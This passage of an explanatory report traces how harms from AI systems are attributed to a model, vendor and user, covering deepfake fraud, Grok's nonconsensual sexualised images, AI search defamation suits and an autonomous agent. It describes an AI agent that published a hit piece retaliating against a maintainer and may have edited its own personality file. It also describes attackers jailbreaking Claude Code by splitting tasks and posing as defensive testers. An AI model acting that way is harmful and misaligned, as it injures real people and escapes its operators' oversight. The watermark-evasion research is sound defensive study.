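The police figures almost certainly undercount AI-enabled fraud as well. Police received 9,204 reports of telephone scams in 2024, and a victim who never suspects that a voice is synthetic has no reason to mention AI. The Arup employee learned that the people on his call were fake because he could check with the real ones. The three cases in eleven months are better read as those in which someone noticed a deepfake and police recorded it as one.

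### What vendors can see

A company that finds abuse in its own logs already knows which AI system was used, information that the Arup investigators lack.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described such a case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 its staff noticed suspicious activity in accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days they mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations. The operators had tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. They had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the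 work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

The account records showed how these small tasks fitted together. Because the operators relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, a victim with access only to its own servers could have discovered the break-in without learning that an AI agent was involved, let alone which one.

Identifying the operator took more inference. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it did not publicly name any individuals or release the technical indicators, such as network addresses, that outside researchers would need to check the conclusion. The claim that the operators used Claude is much easier to accept on Anthropic's word, since the company was reading its own logs and had little to gain from falsely blaming its own product.

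Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November 2025, about two months after detecting it. Public system attribution was therefore slower than in the robocall case, even though private system attribution was immediate. The delay from the first harmful act is unknown because Anthropic said when it detected the campaign but not when the first intrusion occurred.

Account records can be useful even when the names on the accounts are false. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations against its competitors, but they illustrate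 the kind of evidence a vendor can combine across thousands of accounts.

A vendor can observe only what happens on its own service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a Telegram bot that helped people run romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot's makers advertised Claude as the "high EQ" option for writing emotionally convincing messages, alongside image tools. Anthropic could see the requests that reached Claude, but it could not tell from its own logs what another company's image generator produced for the same scam or which victims eventually paid.

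Vendors also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but such reports do not give the number of suspected abuses that staff investigated without success. A company may publish a case to show that its monitoring works, or withhold one because publishing it could embarrass the company, create legal risk or help other attackers. Average delays calculated from these reports would therefore omit an unknown number of censored cases.

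## Sexual images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the Elon Musk company that also owned X. A user would reply to someone's photo with a request, such as putting the person in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the altered picture in the thread. This identified the AI system immediately, whereas identifying it took four days for the Biden robocall and has still not happened publicly for the Arup call. The account that made the request was usually visible too, although identifying the person behind it may require X's records.

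### From the first requests to the restrictions

It is harder to say when the harm began. The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would edit images of women on request to show them in underwear or swimwear, but the practice didn't become widespread until late December. The research group AI Forensics began its sample of posts on 25 December, which is a reasonable date for the start of widespread use.

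Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was complying, according to ICTbusiness' *UK Opens Probe into X and Grok*. X then limited the feature to paying users. Late on 14 January, 20 days into the wave, xAI said it had restricted image editing for everyone, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026).

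The restrictions had gaps. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear the next morning. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still online. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok kept producing sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

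### How many images

Outsiders could estimate the scale without xAI's logs because Grok had posted the images publicly. Paul Bouchaud analysed 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January for AI Forensics. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people who appeared to be women and 2% people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The ages are estimates from Google's Gemini model, so the 2% figure is rough.

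The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. Its AI-assisted review classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Because that last count is small, sampling error alone gives the estimate of 23,000 a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

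The New York Times gave a lower estimate. It counted 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Much of the difference probably comes from how each group defined "sexualised" and which people it included. None of the three estimates shows how many of the people depicted had consented, and all three leave out images that users made in Grok's separate app and never posted.

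The CCDH figure has since been repeated as more certain than it is. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of a range, and CCDH's category of sexualised images may include some that don't meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse images.

### Who answers for Grok

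Knowing which system made the images did not settle who was legally responsible. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover illegal images that a chatbot makes in a one-to-one exchange. Ofcom could therefore act on an image that appeared on X but not on an identical one that a user received in the Grok app.

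Ofcom also ran its own tests of X and Grok, using accounts and devices it controlled, as part of an audit it announced in February. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X had closed a gap in its age checks for pornography, and that this gap was not directly related to the Grok reports. Before it can fine X, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice, consider X's response and reach a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By 5 December the case had been open for 327 days, and Ofcom had announced no provisional finding.

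The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. The Commission had still not reached a decision on 3 December, when Vergnolle pointed out that X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

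That omission could also affect how the EU's AI Act is applied. Amendments signed in July 2026 give the Commission powers over AI systems embedded in very large platforms. The official text makes the platform's own risk assessment the "first point of entry" for examining such a system. If the platform has left the system out of its assessment, the Commission has little to start from.

Neither regulator had made a legal finding by day 345, counting from 25 December, so the full delay is not yet known. In the robocall case, the FCC had fined Kramer by day 253, although a court judgment against him took 670 days. Grok was named at once, but these regulators have still been no faster than the FCC.

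### Apps built on another company's model

Many image apps send the user's photo and prompt to a vendor, which runs the model and returns a picture. The vendor's logs list the app as the customer, and the app's own records show which user made the request. To trace a picture to a user, an investigator may need both sets of records and a way to match them, such as the time of the request.

It can be hard to tell which model an app uses, as a lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers shows. They sued xAI in federal court in California on 16 March 2026, according to Quartz's *Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI*. Their complaint says that someone turned photos of them as minors into sexual images and videos. Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk’s xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) reports that the images spread on Discord and Telegram, where people traded them for other abuse material.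 The perpetrator had not used Grok or X, according to WPLN's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk’s xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The plaintiffs alleged instead that the images came from an outside app that had licensed xAI's model.

In July the plaintiffs added Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator, as a defendant. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes the new allegation that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". Almost four months earlier, the lawyers had publicly named another company's model. The app may have used both, or the first attribution may have been wrong. Either way, the attribution goes from the phone to the app and then to the app's supplier, and press accounts of the complaint mention no forensic test of the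 images.

The available evidence depends heavily on which company's model the app used. According to Silicon Canals' *Tennessee teens sue xAI*, the plaintiffs allege that xAI keeps the output of its licensed apps on its own servers. If so, xAI could confirm or refute the link by searching for the images. Stability's models are open-weight (freely downloadable), so if the app ran its own copy, Stability would have no record of the request. Stability has said that it takes safety seriously and has "implemented robust safeguards".

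The July complaint also added a Wyoming woman whose stepfather allegedly used Grok itself to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one childhood photo. In her case, the vendor and the system were known from the start, and the delay was in finding the user. According to the complaint, xAI sent a single tip in February, without the images or the man's network address, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. The company allegedly withheld the address despite repeated requests from officials. Police eventually found and charged the man. xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July, did not respond to NPR's request for comment. The centre said in March that many companies' reports lack usable information because the law does not require it.

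### A nudify service with hidden owners

The vendor of a well-known product may still be unknown. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudify" app called ClothOff to make nude images of female classmates from clothed photographs. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show why controls on an app's users may not protect the people depicted, who never used it. Investigators identified the app and the students fairly easily, and a youth court sentenced 15 of the students to a year's probation in 2024.

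Finding out who ran ClothOff took much more work. The Guardian published the results of a six-month investigation in February 2024, about five months after the Almendralejo images circulated. Its reporters followed customers' payments to a London-registered company that appeared to be a front, and linked the service to several people, including a brother and sister in Belarus. The brother denied any connection. This was an attribution by journalists with limited confidence, not a legal finding.

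As in the bank-transfer frauds, the money was a better lead than the images. When a vendor is anonymous, police also do not know whom to ask for its logs, which are the only records that could connect a picture to a customer.

### Marks and fingerprints in images

The images carried Grok's name only because Grok's account had posted them. Once someone saves an image and shares it elsewhere, an investigator has to rely on provenance data or on traces the generator left in the image.

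#### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern that a vendor adds to an image's pixels when its model generates the image. Google DeepMind's SynthID uses one neural network to embed the pattern and another to detect it. The pattern extends across the picture, so it can survive ordinary cropping and compression. A match points to a system that embeds SynthID, mainly Google's own. It identifies the account only if the vendor also encoded something it can link to an account through its logs.

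Identifying an account is statistically harder than identifying a vendor. Suppose a watermark carries a code of *n* bits. In an unmarked image, each bit that the detector reads has an even chance of agreeing with any given code. The probability that at least *k* bits agree by chance is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2ⁿ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of *n*. With 48 bits, at least 41 will agree about once in 3.2 million unmarked images. That is strong evidence if the vendor uses a single code. But if it gives each of 10 million accounts a different code and searches them all, an unmarked image will match about three accounts by chance. The vendor then needs a stricter threshold or a longer code, and a longer code is harder to hide in the image and to recover after damage.

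A determined user can often remove a watermark. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked seven published schemes by changing the frequency patterns where watermarks must be embedded. The attack did not need access to the detector and cut the detection rate for the most resistant scheme to 43%. Not finding a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's model did not make an image.

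#### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record can identify the software that made the image and any later edits. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The vendor signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature and recalculate the hash to see whether the file has changed.

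A valid signature is better evidence than a watermark match because forging a signature would require the vendor's key. It identifies the signer, usually the vendor, and often the product, but normally not the account. However, screenshots do not preserve the record, and some websites remove it by discarding metadata from uploads. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

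#### Generator fingerprints

Investigators can look for statistical fingerprints in an image without the vendor's cooperation. Image generators build a picture from a smaller internal representation, which can leave faint patterns in the pixels or their frequencies. As with synthetic speech, a classifier can use these patterns to suggest which model or family of models made the image, but it cannot identify the account that was used.

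This could be useful for an app built on another company's model, because the traces would probably point to the underlying model whatever name the app used. Testing the Tennessee images might in principle help show whether they came from xAI's model or Stability's. The test would be less reliable if the app's makers had retrained the model or the files had passed through several messaging services.

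These methods also work poorly when someone deliberately tries to defeat them. *Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) tested 14 of them on images from 12 generators. Success rates for removing the fingerprint were often above 80% for attackers who knew how the classifier worked, and often above 50% for those with limited access. Making an image appear to come from a specific other generator was harder but sometimes possible. A fingerprint is best treated as a lead to check against account records or a seized phone.

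### Marking laws

Lawmakers in the EU and California now require many vendors to mark what their models produce. Several of the duties are only months old.

| Applies from | Law | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of new systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form |
| 2 August 2026 | California AI Transparency Act | Large providers must supply visible and machine-readable disclosures for images, video and audio, and a free detection tool |
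| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | The EU duty extends to systems already on the market before 2 August |
| 1 January 2027 | California AI Transparency Act | Large platforms must detect and display provenance data |
| 1 January 2028 | California AI Transparency Act | Duties begin for makers of cameras and other recording devices |

According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the mark required by the EU must disclose that the content was artificially generated or manipulated. It does not have to name the AI system used.

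The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* is more useful for attributing a file to a system. It covers generators with more than a million monthly users or visitors, and it requires each provider's free tool to show whether that provider's system created or altered a file. The hidden disclosure must also give the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The free tool must not reveal personal data, but a provider that still has its logs could use the identifier to find the account.

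From January, platforms must stop removing this information and let users inspect it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). That addresses the weakness The Washington Post found, though people can still remove the information by taking a screenshot.

The law also covers licensed apps like the one in the first Tennessee complaint. A vendor that learns that a licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). Hoodline's *Nude Deepfake Nightmare* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say their images had no mark showing they were synthetic. Those images predate the law, however. Revoking a licence will also do little to stop a developer who has already downloaded a model.

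Nudify services have little reason to mark their images, and the EU has banned these services since 2 December. Providers may not offer a system there that is intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the ban also covers general-purpose systems not intended for this use if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

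A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. Those companies can restrict an app's distribution even if nobody knows who owns it.

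## False statements in Google's AI search summaries

Google often shows an AI Overview, a summary that its Gemini model writes, above the ordinary search results. Around 2 September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Isanti, Minnesota, found an AI Overview that described their company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company.

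The system was identifiable immediately, as Grok was, because the text appeared on Google's own results page. Google was both vendor and operator, so nobody had to trace an account. But by 5 December 2026, 824 days after Wolf River found the statement, no court appears to have decided whether Google is liable for it. The open questions are what Google displayed and to whom, which version of the model wrote it and from what sources, and whether Wolf River lost any business because of it.

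### What Google displayed

Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) reproduces AI Overviews from several searches. They all linked the company to a lawsuit by the attorney general, but the details conflicted. One dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third referred to settlements that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Some wrongly described Wolf River as a lender.

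The attorney general had sued other solar companies in 2022 and solar lenders in 2024. The first AI Overview linked to four pages: a newspaper article, a customer review, the attorney general's 2022 announcement and a KROC News report about that announcement. Wolf River says neither the announcement nor the KROC report mentions the company. It does not say this about the article or the review, so Gemini may have combined criticism of Wolf River on one page with a lawsuit against other firms on another. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, and the links beside an answer do not prove which text the model used.

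Wolf River reported the error through Google's feedback feature and wrote to its customers to correct it, according to Ampers' *A Minnesota Company Takes on the Internet's Biggest Search Engine*. One of the company's founders said similar false results kept appearing for slightly different searches. Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit", which led people to the false summaries.

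### Whether the statement caused the losses

The complaint lists four customers who backed out between 3 and 11 March 2025, at a loss of about $390,000 in business. The evidence that Google was the cause varies by customer. A customer with a $150,000 contract cited publications on Google, and the complaint describes that customer's concerns in almost the same words as the AI Overview. A non-profit organisation mentioned "several lawsuits in the last year", which does not closely match any of the summaries in the complaint. Another customer sent a screenshot of the false statement, but the complaint does not list a cancelled contract for that customer.

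Some customers may have read the claim elsewhere. A Reddit user repeated it on 27 February 2025, and Wolf River says that its competitors did too. Wolf River argues that the Reddit user and the competitors were all relying on Google, but a court would need evidence that each of them was.

The company's larger figures are harder to assess. In a letter to Google, it said it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and by June 2025 it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. All the cancellations itemised in the complaint date from 2025, so they do not support the 2024 figure, although the company may have other evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, calls the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River has evidence of specific lost sales and does not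 appear to be a public figure. In US defamation law, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, while private plaintiffs can often win by proving negligence.

### Seven months on the choice of court

Wolf River served the complaint on 14 March 2025, and Google moved the case from state to federal court on 9 June. A defendant may do this when the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, but it must act within 30 days of when it can tell that the case qualifies. The complaint asked for more than $50,000 on each of several counts. The $24.7 million figure was in the accompanying letter.

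Google argued that the letter had not started the time limit for moving the case to federal court, citing an appeals court ruling that a settlement letter was too vague to do so. It also pointed out that the complaint had not properly stated Wolf River's citizenship. Judge Jeffrey Bryan rejected both arguments on 9 January 2026 and returned the case to Minnesota's state court, seven months after Google had moved it. He did not decide whether the AI Overviews were defamatory, and no later ruling appears to be public.

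### Why the same search can give a different answer

Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) explains that older voice assistants such as Alexa retrieve fixed answers, whereas a generative system composes new text for each prompt. An AI Overview can disappear when the user closes the page, while an article that an AI agent posts online may remain available to investigators.

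A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), summed over all possible tokens *j*

The system usually picks the next token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. The temperature *T* controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge at a single word, and one may mention a lawsuit that the other leaves out.

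Search summaries also vary for other reasons. Google may retrieve different web pages from one day to the next, replace the model or change its instructions. Once newspapers have covered a lawsuit against Google, a new search may find those articles and summarize the dispute instead of repeating the original error. The web addresses in the Wolf River complaint show that two of the AI Overviews, with different wording, answered the identical search for "wolf river electric lawsuit".

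Failing to reproduce a false statement is weak evidence that it never appeared. Suppose the statement occurs in 5% of answers to a certain search, and each attempt is independent. The chance that 20 attempts all miss it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An investigator would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming Google has changed nothing in the meantime. Reproducing the statement shows that the system can produce it, but not that a particular customer saw it.

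### Evidence of what was shown

A screenshot is the most obvious substitute for an answer that no longer appears. It preserves the wording and can show the date, but it is easy to crop or forge and does not normally identify the model version. It may also leave out a warning. Wolf River says that the notice "Generative AI is experimental" appeared only after a reader clicked "Show more", so a screenshot of the first view would not contain it. Wolf River also gave the web address of each search, but opening one runs the search again instead of retrieving the old answer.

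Google's server records, if Google kept them, could be much better evidence because they could show the exact text, the time, the model version, the pages retrieved and the number of people who received the answer. Wolf River can get them only from Google, normally through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. By then Google may have deleted them, unless a law or court order required it to keep them.

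Customers can testify that they read the statement and cancelled because of it, which server records cannot show. But they may not remember the wording well, and a customer who also disliked the price may not know which reason was decisive. The best evidence for a single lost sale would be a dated screenshot from the customer, a matching server record and a message cancelling the contract because of the statement.

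Exact wording matters even more when the AI exaggerates a real document. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy blog, 2026) describes what it counts as the eighth and ninth US defamation suits over AI output, both of which allege this kind of exaggeration. One plaintiff had in fact faced charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. A court would have to compare the AI's summary with the published allegations, and a difference of a few words could decide the case.

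### Walters and the reader who did not believe it

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the parties knew both what the chatbot had written and who had read it. On 3 May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT instead described a non-existent case in which the group's founder accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group, and it produced the text of a complaint. Walters sued OpenAI 33 days after the conversation. The conversation became an exhibit to Riehl's testimony.

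The lawsuit still took 714 days, including a move to federal court and back. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters had not shown that Riehl believed the output. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that Riehl admitted he had not believed it. The ruling also relied on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be inaccurate. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, says the judge accepted all its arguments, including that Walters could not recover damages or prove even negligence. The complete record helped OpenAI because Riehl, the only known reader, could testify that he had not believed the false statement.

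Walters's lawyers argued in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that OpenAI's disclaimers proved it knew ChatGPT invented facts. They compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway. If disclaimers were enough to avoid liability, they wrote, "the law of libel would be very different indeed". OpenAI's position is easier to defend where actual malice is the test, because knowing that a system sometimes makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular statement about Walters is false. There was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to doubt that statement before Riehl received it.

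### Starbuck and repeated warnings

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely identified him as a participant in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The two sides settled four months later, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026), so no court decided whether Meta was at fault.

He complained about Google for longer before suing. On 13 December 2023 he posted on X that Google's Bard chatbot was falsely linking him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. Google's legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He sued on 22 October over 22 outputs from the previous ten weeks, which included invented accusations of rape and a made-up criminal record.

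Google said that day that the claims mostly concerned Bard errors "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But the 22 outputs in Starbuck's claim date from August to October 2025, after Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Google's response may be true of the statements he reported in 2023.

On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The judge's opinion (Adams, 2026) uses "Google AI" for all the products involved. That was specific enough to identify the defendant, but the version may matter later, because a warning about Bard is better evidence that Google knew about Gemini's errors if the same fault caused errors in both systems.

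Google raised four main defences:

- **Publication:** Starbuck had not shown who received the 22 outputs. If he was the only person who saw them, nobody else could have thought less of him because of them.
- **Disclaimers:** Google's warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not take the outputs as fact.
- **Fault:** Starbuck had not shown that the people responsible for the outputs knew they were false or acted recklessly.
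- **Damage:** Tennessee law, which Google said should apply, does not presume that a false statement caused harm, and Starbuck had not shown enough.

To show that other people had seen the false statements, Starbuck relied mainly on an output from Google's AI that put the number of users given false information about him at 2,843,917. Google replied that he was asking the court to trust a system that he accused of constantly inventing facts. This is a strong objection to using the number as evidence, because a chatbot does not normally have access to its vendor's usage records and can invent a user count. Adams nevertheless let the allegation stand, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim is possible. Starbuck also said that two people had asked him about false claims they had seen, though his lawyer acknowledged that the two would probably have to be named and questioned.

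The judge postponed the question of the disclaimers because there was no evidence of which warnings Google had shown to which readers. The court did not have the contents of the 2025 letters either. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could correct them, they would be the kind of evidence of fault that Walters lacked. The ruling lets Starbuck seek evidence through discovery, but it does not establish that any of his allegations are true.

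### Correction and resolution

| Case | Earliest dated notice to the company | Correction | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf River v. Google | 14 March 2025, when Wolf River served its complaint; earlier feedback is undated | False statement still online when Wolf River signed its complaint, 191 days after finding it | None known after 631 days |
| Walters v. OpenAI | 5 June 2023, when Walters sued | Unclear; the statement was in a private chat | Judgment for OpenAI after 714 days |
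| Starbuck v. Meta | April 2025 at the latest, when Starbuck sued | Unclear | Settlement about four months after he sued |
| Starbuck v. Google | 13 December 2023 | By the end of 2023 for Bard, according to Google; Starbuck alleges new falsehoods until October 2025 | None known after 1,088 days |

In all four cases, the product was known as soon as someone noticed the statement. The parties have since been disputing fault, publication, damage and the choice of court, so identifying the system faster would not have shortened any of the cases. Better records of what the systems displayed might have narrowed some of the disputes, though such records did not help the plaintiff in Walters's case.

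Correcting one answer may not stop the same error from returning in different words. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google falsely described him as serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he told Google about them. A federal judge allowed part of his case to proceed in September, but his allegations remain unproven.

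Two publishers in Munich got a ruling much sooner. According to ASIS International (2026), they sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in 2026 over AI Overviews that linked them to fraudulent schemes, and Google did not correct the statements. By 12 June, less than six months after the letter, a German court had held Google liable. Google said it would appeal, according to Foo's Reuters article *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

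## The agent that attacked a software maintainer

On 11 February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change that the agent submitted. The article came from an account that anyone could have opened, whereas in the defamation suits against Google and OpenAI everyone knew which company's product had produced the words. By 5 December, 297 days after the article was published, nobody appears to have confirmed publicly who ran the agent or which model wrote the article.

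### From the rejected code to an anonymous reply

Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands it takes part. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners to practice on, so he considered it routine to reject the agent's code. The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words, which mixed his real record of contributions with invented details and blamed the rejection on insecurity and prejudice. The agent later apologized, but the article stayed up.

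The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page dates the incident to 11 February. Activity records from GitHub, the site where programmers propose and review such changes, are consistent with that date. Shambaugh used them to show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in.

Observers publicly identified the agent software in about a day. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted on 12 February that the account's profile was full of crab and lobster emoji, a running joke among users of OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a free program that lets a language model act as an agent on a user's own computer. It supplies the tools and the schedule, while a separate model writes the text. Public system attribution is still incomplete for the model.

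In his first post, Shambaugh asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He wanted to know which model it used and what was in SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. A day later nobody had claimed the agent, and he asked readers to help analyse its activity. The following week he asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove they controlled the account without revealing their name.

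The operator replied anonymously around 17 February, six days after the article. According to Shambaugh, the operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology, which began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion site, the operator wrote, "I'm not going to tell you who I am." By 21 February the operator had deleted the virtual machine and the server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

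### What remains unproved

Whoever wrote the reply could publish on the agent's own blog, which is good evidence that they controlled the agent but does not identify them. A Hacker News commenter mentioned an amateur attempt to unmask the operator, which nobody appears to have confirmed. The AI Incident Database still lists the deployer as unknown. Public attribution of the operator is therefore a censored case, with a delay of at least 297 days.

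The evidence doesn't establish Shambaugh's claim that the agent is untraceable. GitHub, the model providers and the company hosting the server may all have held account records, and another Hacker News commenter pointed out that GitHub could identify the operator if a court ordered it to. There is no public sign that anyone sought such an order. Shambaugh himself found clues to the operator's location and background but withheld them because he did not want a witch hunt. Nobody used powers comparable to those in the robocall case, where investigators had Kramer's name within 17 days because the FCC could demand records from phone companies.

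The model is equally uncertain. Because the operator switched between several, even they might need logs to say which one wrote the article.

How far a human directed the attack is the hardest thing to establish. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. He cites the speed of the research and writing, the style of the posts and the uninterrupted activity as evidence of autonomy. The operator's post had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe, which suggests a person typed it in a word processor.

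The activity record shows that software was running the account, but it doesn't rule out human direction, because an operator could have sent one instruction during the first eight hours without leaving any trace on GitHub. The operator admits to sending short messages, such as "respond how you want", and had an obvious reason to play down anything more specific. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also reports that people had been posing as AI on Moltbook, a weeks-old social network for agents, which is another reason for caution.

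The agent's own account doesn't help much. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself. A language model can produce either statement even if it is false.

Even if nobody ordered the article, it is unclear who wrote the personality file behind it. The file, SOUL.md, described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the combative lines appeared. The operator may have written them, or the agent may have added them while running unsupervised. A dated history of the file could show which happened, but the operator published only one version.

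### Tracing an agent with a canary

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the vendor account behind an agent that is still active. The victim can see the agent's messages, code or network traffic, but doesn't know which vendor to ask. The vendor can see the text sent to its model and the text returned, along with the time and account for each call, but not what the agent does with that text. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in this position in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and each company began investigating separately.

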